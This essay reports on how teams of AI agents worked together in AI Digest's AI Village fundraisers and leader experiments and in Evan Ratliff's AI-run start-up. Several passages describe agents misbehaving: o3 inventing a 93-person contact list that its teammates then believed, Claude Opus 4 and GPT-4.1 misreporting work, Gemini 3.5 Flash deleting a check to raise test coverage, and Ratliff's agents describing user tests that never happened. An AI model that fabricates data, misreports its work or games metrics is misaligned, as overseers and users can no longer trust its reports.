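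Real software isn't quite that fragile, because tests and later repairs catch many mistakes. But when parts depend on each other, repairs create more work. An agent has to find out what changed, understand why, and adjust its own code before someone makes another change. The pairs in Khatua and colleagues' tasks failed at this even though each agent had only one partner to track.

Designers can alter how much the parts of a project depend on each other. Carlini did this for the kernel by changing a test, and Cursor's planners did it by handing out tasks that workers could finish alone. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did something similar by keeping to their own files. But agents that never touch each other's code can avoid every conflict and still produce parts that don't fit together. In a game, for example, the combat system has to suit the map, the characters and the rules.

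Unrelated tasks can still depend on each other if they share a resource. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

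## The AI Village fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, has twice asked the agents in its AI Village to raise money for charity. The agents run on different companies' models and work towards one open-ended goal at a time. Fundraising gives them less feedback than coding, where an agent can run a test to find out whether its change works. Donations depend on people outside the team, who rarely explain why they gave or didn't.

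The AI Village grew out of Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal to give 100 agents a computer each and stream what they did. AI Digest started it in April 2025 with four agents and a shared goal. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and accounts for email and documents, and they all share a group chat. In the fundraisers, agents had no individual scores, so an agent gained nothing by holding back effort.

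### Turns and memory

An agent in the Village acts one step at a time. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the scaffold sends the model a prompt describing its situation and tools, along with its memory and recent events, including chat messages and its own latest actions. The model replies with a single action, such as a click, a command or a message to the group. The Village's server carries it out, takes a screenshot and adds the screenshot to the next prompt.

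Over hours of work, this history would outgrow what the model can read at once, so after about 40 actions the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to keep. The scaffold then adds these notes to the end of the agent's memory and starts a new session. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to condense it.

An agent can lose a whole line of work by leaving a fact out of its notes. Binksmith says that an agent will sometimes stop recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again, which from outside looks like giving up. A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. Suppose an agent notes that a donor list is probably in a shared folder but that it hasn't checked. After two rewrites, the note may say only that the list is in the folder. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes this problem in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A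 World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. She also found that agents kept exhaustive records but seldom went back to them, although they could search the Village's history.

AI Digest's website has a page for each goal and each agent, with activity counts and a story of what happened. Claude models write the stories, which carry a warning that they may contain mistakes. The *GPT-4o* page, for example, describes the agent as working until day 190, although the dates on that page show that it left after 12 days. The counts and the staff's posts are better evidence than the stories.

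### Who did what in 2025

The agents' first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as possible for it. They worked about two hours a day for 30 days, according to the staff's account, Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. They chose Helen Keller International, later added the Malaria Consortium, and raised $1,984 in all, $1,481 for the first and $503 for the second.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent to stay for the whole fundraiser, and Tekofsky calls it unambiguously the top performer. It set up the first donation page and a Twitter account, posted regularly, answered questions from the public, sent a press release and wrote a post for a forum on effective charity. Hardly any other agent kept a social media campaign going.

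Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly attempted the same things as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did them worse. It tried and failed to set up a donation page while Claude 3.7 Sonnet set one up. AI Digest replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Pro on day 23. Gemini's main achievement was getting a banner image to its teammates through a different file-sharing service after the usual one repeatedly failed.

GPT-4o paused itself day after day, and the staff never found out why. On day 12 they replaced it with GPT-4.1, which stayed active but took on tasks, such as creating a Twitter account, and then dropped them. It also wrote documents that nobody used and misreported what other agents had done. The staff eventually asked it to go to sleep.

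o1 and its successor o3 each specialised. The agents had divided up the social media platforms, and o1 got Reddit, where it tried to earn enough points from comments to be allowed to post. Reddit suspended it as a bot before it got that far. o3 replaced it on day 13 and made images for the campaign, which it eventually managed to share.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of the money is harder to establish than its share of the work. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky credits it with most of the $1,984 but doesn't explain how she attributes a donation to one agent. Viewers gave most of the money, and even those who donated because they enjoyed the Village as a whole had to use a page that some agent had set up.

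### Trackers that nobody could open

Splitting the platforms between agents was a sensible way to divide the work, and the agents also made images for each other's accounts. But they duplicated work on tracking donations, and they spent so much time on documents, progress trackers and reports that the staff had to urge them to do something else. Even then, Tekofsky writes, they were easily distracted or didn't know what to do next.

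A file-sharing fault probably caused some of the duplication. According to AI Digest's summary of the 2025 goal, agents set their documents to open for anyone with the link, but their teammates still got an error page. An agent that can't open the group's tracker has to ask for the figures or start its own tracker. The agents also wrote more documents about the sharing problem. On the last day, according to the same summary, only o3 could see o3's spreadsheets, so the others posted their updates in the chat and o3 copied them across.

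An agent can also finish a document alone, without needing a stranger to reply. According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* page, the agent spent three computer sessions planning Twitter updates before it posted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the group's most productive member, so the habit can't by itself explain why the others achieved less.

Donations continued as the paperwork grew. The last memory on AI Digest's *o1* page, from about two weeks in, records a total of $400. If that is right, the group raised four fifths of its money after GPT-4o and o1 had left. That doesn't prove their replacements raised it, because the Twitter account and the audience had also had more time to grow.

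### The 2026 fundraiser

AI Digest set the same goal again on 2 April 2026, the Village's first anniversary. The Village had many more agents by then, but only a small group took part, to keep the comparison fair: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two others joining near the end. The opening message told the agents that they were a team and should remember to collaborate (AI Digest, *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, 2026). The agents chose Doctors Without Borders as their charity.

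These agents could do much more than their predecessors. They built a 29-page campaign site, produced videos, and made a quiz and other games. They raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the first fundraiser's total.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop in donations mainly to a lack of human interest. In 2025 anyone could join the group chat, and visitors helped the agents, teased them and gave money. AI Digest had closed the chat to everyone but the agents by the 2026 fundraiser. AI agents had also become common at work, so a fundraiser run by them was less of a novelty.

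The rules on contacting people had changed too. The 2026 agents needed the staff's approval before writing to strangers or posting on websites meant for people, and the staff approved only messages of substantial value to the recipient. An appeal for money doesn't easily meet that standard. The agents got a tool for requesting approval on day 13 of the campaign, but a bug lost that day's requests.

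With so few donors, a couple of gifts could also change the total a lot. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* page mentions a plateau at $360 from 15 donors. The final total was $510 from 17 donors, so nearly 30% of the money came in while the number of donors rose by only two. Even under identical conditions, a difference of a few hundred dollars between two teams could depend on whether one generous person was watching. The totals are therefore very weak evidence of which team worked together better.

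A mistake about the target accidentally provided a small test of motivation. For the first 12 days, the agents believed that the 2025 group had raised only $232, a figure from one of the old donation pages. They had passed it and were celebrating when an organiser told them the real total. They had raised $300 by then, and they raised another $210 in the remaining ten days. The higher target may have motivated them, but donations didn't noticeably speed up.

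### Reaching the wrong audience

The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. They had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village, and Tekofsky says they carried on. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, an agent blogging platform with 37 writers. GPT-5.4's Twitter account barely reached ten followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had attracted hundreds the year before.

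The approval rule may have reinforced this, because it didn't apply to messages sent to other AIs, the audience least likely to have any money. An agent looking for something useful to do could post on ClawPrint immediately but had to wait for permission to approach a person.

The agents also worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". In Kozobarich's account, they put more effort into building and promoting ways to check the campaign than into reaching donors. When the campaign had three supporters, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) thanked readers in a forum post and pointed them to a "machine-readable state packet". AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* gave the total from five supporters and listed two live data feeds where readers could confirm it, one of which showed $0.

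Donors have good reason to ask where their money will go when an AI agent requests it, but they can learn most of this from a link to a well-known charity's official donation page. Further proof helps only people who have already found the campaign. Kozobarich acknowledges that reaching people was harder for the agents than building checks, given the rules on contact and the agents' reluctance to open social media accounts. Still, the agents treated trust as the obstacle to donations, though there was little evidence that it was. Their focus on verification resembles the preference of Cursor's coding agents for small, safe changes, since an agent can complete a verification page without anyone's help or permission.

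Some of the activity had no audience. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor what was going on, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being assigned new tasks. One human supporter got the agents to do something useful several times, by telling GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, and by pointing out broken links and a misleading thank-you note generator.

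### Was GPT-4o a free-rider?

Tekofsky calls GPT-4o the team's slacker. AI Digest's activity counts complicate that description:

| Agent | Active hours per day | Messages per active hour | Computer actions per active hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 13 | 109 |
| o1 | 2.3 | 12 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 | 16 | 120 |

The last two rows include work on later goals, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's daily hours are higher because the Village later ran for longer each day. The rows for GPT-4o and o1 come almost entirely from the same two weeks. GPT-4o was active for about a third less time per day than o1, which fits its habit of pausing. But it took more actions per active hour, so its daily total of about 164 computer actions was close to o1's 173 and well above the 117 of its replacement, GPT-4.1.

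Much of GPT-4o's activity achieved nothing because it lacked the skill to use its computer, not because it was saving effort. Its page describes it repeatedly opening a drawing program when it meant to check its email, and getting stuck on the same screen for days while setting up a cryptocurrency donation wallet. o1 was not saving effort either, but it had similar trouble and spent six days trying to email a press release, at times with the subject line ending up in the recipient's address box.

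In other cases the tools or websites were at fault, and more diligence from the agents would not have helped. For example, a shared file returned an error, and o1 lost access to Reddit after the site identified it as a bot.

Every agent got distracted, including the best one. Visitors to the chat made many requests that had nothing to do with the fundraiser. They got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to build an arcade game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach mathematics in Spanish. Closing the chat stopped these distractions but also ended the visitors' help and donations.

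Some agents were truly idle, though less often than the uneven results suggest. GPT-4o's pauses are the clearest case. o1 once reported that it was waiting for two teammates to finish research, and Kimi K2.6, which joined late in 2026, also spent time waiting. The agents had no private payoff at stake, so the waiting looks more like a habit from assistant training than free-riding. On the first day, a person in the chat told GPT-4o to stop using its computer, and it did so at once. It is unknown whether this was related to its later pauses.

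GPT-4.1, by contrast, did harm by being active. AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* page describes it posting more than 40 nearly identical messages in half an hour, all reporting that it was waiting for o3 to release some email drafts. Every chat message also goes into the other agents' prompts, so an agent that posts 46 messages an hour uses up its teammates' attention. Its reputation for dropping tasks is less well supported. It followed through on 75% of 24 requests from other agents, compared with 81% of 116 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, these figures leave out jobs that an agent took on by itself and then abandoned.

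To test whether working in a group made any of these agents try less, AI Digest would have had to run the same agent both alone and in the group. It would also have needed several copies of each agent, because each model has only one instance in the Village, with one memory. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded its own misclicks as system faults and then expected more faults. A fresh copy might not have developed that expectation, and another copy of GPT-4o might not have kept pausing.

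### The list of 93 contacts

A single agent made the most damaging mistake during the goal after the first fundraiser, when the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the number 93 in its name.

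All four agents then spent four days looking for the contact list, even though people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 finally tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced one made up of the agents themselves and the Village's help desk.

o3 probably didn't set out to deceive anyone. In Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the staff describe its habit of inventing plausible placeholder data when it couldn't find the real thing, and later forgetting that the data was fake. The memory system makes this easy, since a rewrite can drop the word "placeholder" and keep the number. The other agents tended to accept what o3 told them and save it in their own memories. After that, each could find support for the claim in its notes and in the notes of its teammates, although everything went back to one invention.

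The organisers had to correct a similar belief about lost replies to the event's signup form. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), they told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the replies and that all of them had then recorded the claim.

Tekofsky estimates that the contact list took more than eight hours of every agent's time, or at least 32 hours for the four agents. GPT-4o, the agent most notorious for idling, would have worked about ten more hours in its 12 days if it had been active for as long each day as o1. By this rough estimate, the group lost three times as much time to the confident false claim about the contact list as to GPT-4o's pauses.

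### One agent against the whole village

AI Digest has also given some of the Village's goals to a single agent. Tekofsky reports that these agents were typically "similarly effective to the whole village", which at the time ran up to 11 agents at once. She gives no figures, doesn't name the goals or models, and says only that there were "a few" runs. She describes the Village as a source of existence proofs rather than controlled measurements.

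The remark is plausible for the first fundraiser. One agent ran the only lasting social media campaign and set up the first donation page, while its teammates' main projects mostly ended in a suspension, an unsent email or an unread document. An agent working alone would also not have had to check false reports from colleagues. But nobody has published a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised money by itself, and viewers donated partly to watch a group of agents get in each other's way.

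Sharing messages did help in a later contest to complete as many computer games as possible in a week. Agents announced in the chat which games they were doing well at, others switched to those games, and the ones that switched scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without shared messages, the agents stuck with whatever game they had tried first. The agents had shared information just as readily when they were looking for the contact list. But an agent that copies a choice of game soon gets a score to judge it by, while an agent that fails to find a file can always conclude that it hasn't looked in the right place.

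## Leaders and reminders in the AI Village

Few goals in the AI Village have a score or a defined end point, so the agents have to judge for themselves when they are done. Kozobarich argues that they have no stable signal to judge by and rely on poor substitutes. A group can then lose momentum, either by stopping while there is still work to do or by continuing with work that no longer advances the goal.

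### Stopping too soon

Claude Sonnet 4.5 once had a series of short sessions in which its tools kept failing. It repeatedly promised that this time it would make progress, then quit 80 minutes early. Other agents declared a task complete without revisiting its purpose. Stopping could also spread. When one agent announced that it was wrapping up for the day, others did the same. The shared chat probably contributed, because another farewell is an easy reply to write after a few have been posted.

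The organisers eventually added an automatic nudge, a message that tells an idle agent to get back to work. Kozobarich says it took repeated nudges to get Sonnet 4.5 working again. A nudge doesn't repair any tools, so the agent's return suggests that it had a habit of stopping, not that its tools were broken.

An agent can also stop early by reporting work it hasn't done. In July 2025 the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goals and test themselves on it. According to AI Digest, the agents spent two weeks on elaborate documentation before someone told them to start testing. After that reminder, Claude Opus 4 seemed to race through more than 50 tests, but Tekofsky says that it had completed only a fraction of them.

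Tekofsky found that agents stayed on task for longer by the end of 2025, but they often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Any team would see some of that decline. If a fundraiser's first appeal reaches most of the people likely to give, the tenth will raise less money however hard the agent works on it. Falling results are therefore weak evidence of falling effort. A better sign of lost momentum is that the agents repeat or polish the obvious tasks instead of looking for a new approach.

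### A scavenger hunt with a dashboard

In August 2025, during a holiday between goals, the organisers encouraged the agents to think of uses for a tool that let them ask people to do things in the physical world. Claude Opus 4 proposed a global artwork visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested something more practical, a scavenger hunt. Over the next five minutes the agents praised each other's ideas as "brilliant" and added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of civic infrastructure and a schedule that followed the sun through 24 time zones. o3 started on a flowchart for the data and planned an analytics dashboard. The agents called the project the Global Data Mosaic.

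Kozobarich points out that each step made sense by itself. A scavenger hunt needs locations, a list of locations needs some record-keeping, and a dashboard is a reasonable addition to the records. But no agent had the job of checking whether the whole plan was still feasible, and agreeing with a suggestion took no effort. The agents then lost two full days because only o3 could open the form for collecting submissions. When a person found a link that worked, some agents discovered that they couldn't type in the form in their browser.

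Nobody was waiting for the result, since this was a holiday, but the same thing has happened to agents with an assigned task. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy, even though they had incentives to make policy. They warned one another about getting bogged down in process, but still added more.

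Asking for more output can make matters worse. TerraLingua, a study that Kozobarich also describes, put agents in a simulated world where they had to gather resources and could leave written works for others. Agents encouraged to be more creative produced more at first, but their society became less stable because they spent less effort on finding their way around and gathering resources.

### An elected leader

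A leader could in principle address both problems by giving idle agents something to do and cutting back plans that have grown too large. The organisers first tried this on 5 January 2026, when they told the agents to elect a leader who would choose the week's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* describes how GPT-5 drew up a timetable and an online ballot that nobody published. The agents waited past the 10:35 deadline and switched to voting in the chat only at 11:25, more than a third of the way through the four-hour day.

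The agents used approval voting, in which each voter can approve as many candidates as it likes. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro received nine approvals each. The Village had about 11 agents at the time, so at least five of them must have approved all three candidates. Approval voting can't separate candidates when voters approve of nearly everyone, so the agents needed a second vote. In that vote, DeepSeek got seven votes and the other two got one between them.

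DeepSeek chose to build an interactive fiction game. Over the next three days, the agents released four rounds of fixes. The first restored a missing scene but created links that led nowhere. The second repaired the links but broke the endings. The third repaired the endings but included leftover development files, which the fourth removed. Along the way, several agents reported that there were no broken links, but the next agent then found some. A second agent's check was clearly useful, but a third agent had to check it too.

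The day after the election, the banner at the top of the agents' instructions still told them to elect a leader, and they wondered whether they had to do it again. GPT-5.1 ruled that the term lasted a week. Three days later the agents held another election anyway, which DeepSeek won by nine votes to none. AI Village explains that every agent's prompt includes a reminder of the current goal so that the agent remembers the specifics. This helps prevent forgetting, but agents may return to a finished job if nobody updates the reminder.

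Gemini 2.5 Pro spent part of the week posting "I am waiting" about every 45 seconds. It had recorded this habit in its memory as a critical flaw and tried to control it by pausing itself. Months earlier, in a week when the agents gave each other therapy for recurring problems, Gemini had stayed quiet for 175 minutes, but the improvement evidently didn't last. For an agent like this, going idle is better than posting these messages, and reminding it to act whenever it pauses would bring them back.

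At the end of the week, the agents who were waiting had a better reason to wait. They had assembled a knowledge base of 40 entries, but the finished archive was on DeepSeek's machine, and DeepSeek could not upload it because it can only work with text. It tried to paste the file into the chat in 12 pieces, but the chat cut off the first one. The others were ready to decode the rest, so more reminders to work would not have helped them.

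### Training a leader on 22 examples

The next attempt began on 26 May 2026, when the organisers asked four agents, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, to fine-tune their own leader, which means training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. The kickoff message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Finetune your leader!* (2026), encouraged them to test each version and keep going until they were happy with it.

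The agents had modest ambitions for the leader. GPT-5.5 described it as a manager who hands out work, with no vision of its own, and Opus 4.7 proposed training a very small model. Their first training set had 35 examples, ten of which were scenarios Opus 4.7 had made up. The rest came from the Village's records. An early version spent its whole time in the Village reasoning about what to click and never discovered the tool for sending chat messages. After 13 versions, the agents reluctantly but unanimously voted for the tenth, although they knew its training data was contaminated. In use, it wrote out the code for its tool calls as chat messages instead of running them.

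On the third day the staff told the agents to train the most capable model they could, which was Kimi K2.6. The agents prompted Kimi to answer as an ideal leader would, collected 22 different examples, and trained Kimi on them so that it would do this without the long prompt. The name of the final version suggests that they expanded these into 64 training examples. That is far too few to teach a model a new skill, but may be enough to teach a style of giving orders. Putting the same examples in the leader's prompt might have worked just as well.

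In one of the agents' tests, trial versions of the leader kept writing placeholders where the goal should have been, and the agents blamed the training data. Claude Opus 4.8, which joined them that day, noticed that the test never told the model its goal. Adding a one-line reminder of the goal raised the same model's score from 0.793 to 0.927 and eliminated its outright failures.

The agents designed this test themselves, and it scored written replies rather than hours of work. It shows that a model can't direct others towards a goal missing from its prompt. It doesn't explain why agents stall in the Village, where the prompt always includes the goal.

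The new leader got stuck almost immediately when it opened the Village's website. The site showed a live view of the leader's screen, so every screenshot the leader took contained its own earlier thoughts. The leader recovered once it closed the tab.

### A week without waiting

For the week of 1 to 5 June 2026, the organisers made the trained agent, now called Fine-Tuned Leader, the permanent leader of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. The kickoff message in AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026) told the leader to keep itself and its team taking actions, and warned against switching to "monitoring or waiting". The followers could replace the leader only if all four voted to, and they would then have to train a new one.

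Within minutes, the leader announced a project called Village Pulse, a dashboard of statistics about the Village, and gave each follower a part to write. A first version was producing reports from live data 17 minutes later. After that, the leader handed out work in rounds, typically three to six a day. Each assignment had a named owner and a condition for acceptance, and the leader repeated the rule "NO pausing. NO searching. NO standing by." in nearly every round.

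By Friday the dashboard had 21 measures of Village activity, and its code passed 392 automated tests. *Follow your leader!* reports 50 pull requests, while AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* reports 60 merged ones. The higher figure may be the last number in the project's list, since GitHub numbers problem reports and pull requests in one sequence and at least one entry was a problem report.

The rule against pausing didn't work on everyone. On the last day, Opus 4.8 repeatedly paused and received several automatic nudges. Gemini 3.5 Flash received nudges nearly every day that week. After finishing a task, it would spend several turns searching the Village's history for new orders instead of finding something useful to do. The leader was the only agent in the room that never needed a nudge.

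According to AI Digest's figures, however, the followers agreed to all 111 of the leader's requests and followed through on 99% of them, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 81%. The comparison is rough, because the models and the work had changed, but it suggests that the team lost more time between tasks than on them.

Handing out work in rounds creates such gaps. In a four-hour day with three to six rounds, each round lasts 40 to 80 minutes, so an agent that finishes its part in 15 minutes has no assigned work for at least another 25. The organisers had also told the followers to obey the leader's instructions, so it was reasonable for them to look for the next one. A shared task list would let an agent take the next item without waiting, as the agents that built the C compiler did. The Village team had written a task queue the week before, as part of a toolkit for working together.

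### How much did the leader contribute?

The Village Pulse dashboard worked, but it listed Adam, a member of the Village's staff, as an AI model, and he appeared to be a highly competitive one. The agents had finished the week by raising test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, to 100%, but high coverage doesn't show that a program counts the right things. Gemini 3.5 Flash closed the last gap by deleting a check that could never have run, which raised the figure without changing the dashboard's output.

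The agents could use the coverage figure to tell when they were done, which most Village goals don't allow. Coverage also gave them something to do on the last day, when the leader ran seven rounds of quality checks. The leader was good at keeping agents busy, as the kickoff message had requested, but nothing in AI Digest's account suggests that anyone asked who would use the dashboard or whether the time would be better spent on another project.

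The followers praised the leader to the end and never called a vote to remove it, but this is weak evidence that they were right to keep it. Even if each of the four had independently had a 50% chance of wanting a new leader, all four would have agreed only one time in 16. A successful vote would also have sent them back to the training they had struggled with the week before. And agents that must never pause have few chances to consider whether their leader is doing a good job.

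There was no comparison group, so it's hard to say how much of the activity was due to the leader. That week the agents had a leader, a kickoff message with instructions to act constantly, automatic nudges and a coding project with tests. Any of these could have kept them active.

On Friday the leader ran out of credits for about an hour, and in that time the others merged pull requests 51 to 58. That is up to eight in an hour, compared with about three an hour over the whole week. This doesn't show that the leader was slowing the team down, because it had already set the direction and late changes may have been smaller. But the work clearly continued without it, as it had on Wednesday when the staff took the leader offline to fix a bug.

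The role did seem to change how the leader itself behaved. Fine-Tuned Leader and the follower Kimi K2.6 ran on versions of the same model, but the leader made 3.7 more requests per hour than it received, while Kimi received 1.1 more than it made, the largest such surplus of received requests in the group. In Anthropic's coding swarms, naming one agent as chief executive had made little difference. The role may have mattered more here because the leader had only four followers, one project and an explicit duty to keep assigning work, although the 22 training examples may also have contributed.

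Nudges respond only to inactivity, so they miss excessive output. In the other chat room that week, where agents were pursuing their own projects, Claude Opus 4.5 built up a collection of 850,000 short philosophical fragments, adding 200,000 in one session. Over four hours that is about 14 a second, so a program must have generated nearly all of them. AI Digest's summary, written by a Claude model, calls this the Village's "most sustained autonomous creative output". Counting actions or files would make Opus 4.5 the most productive agent there, and an idle detector would never interrupt it.

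Some agents in the AI Village spent hours trying to explain why the Village's records were missing two days in late May. They developed theories about faulty indexing and something they called "temporal bleed". Claude Opus 4.7 then pointed out that the two days were a weekend and that, according to the agents' own prompts, the Village ran only on weekdays.

### Agents that wait for a trigger

The journalist Evan Ratliff ran into both problems when he started a company, HurumoAI, in June 2025. Its other founders and employees were all AI agents, five in total, as he explains in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*. He had hoped they would more or less build the company by themselves. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he says they just sat there unless something triggered them, such as a calendar alert, an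 email or a chat message.

Once the agents started talking, they kept going because each one's message triggered the others. One would mention a weekend hike, another would say it loved that trail, and the conversation could run for hours, until the account that paid for the agents ran out of credits.

Whether such a conversation dies out depends on how often agents reply. In a group of five, each message reaches four others. If each of them replies 20% of the time, a message produces 0.8 replies on average, and a typical exchange ends after about five messages. If each replies half the time, a message produces two replies on average, and the exchange will probably never end by itself. Agents trained to be helpful reply far more often than that. Ratliff addressed this by telling them to contribute to a conversation only once or twice. With a limit of two, five agents can send at most ten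 messages.

Ratliff's agents were idle for a different reason than agents in the Village. Ratliff's software did not run an agent until something triggered it, so the agent could not act before then. Scheduling triggers solves that problem. Agents in the Village get turns without a trigger, so an idle agent there has used its turn to pause or wait and needs a reason to do something else.

Triggers don't ensure good judgment either. When someone emailed a suggestion for the product, the agents would start on it without considering whether it was a good idea. They also forgot tasks they had given to a human intern, so they couldn't check whether she had done them.

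If a reminder asks such agents only for a progress report, they may report progress without doing any work. One agent phoned Ratliff to describe user tests with 200 people that never took place, and he estimates that his agents invented about a tenth of what they told him. The company's app was easier to check, because people could try it. Ratliff wrote none of its code, and he says thousands of people use it.
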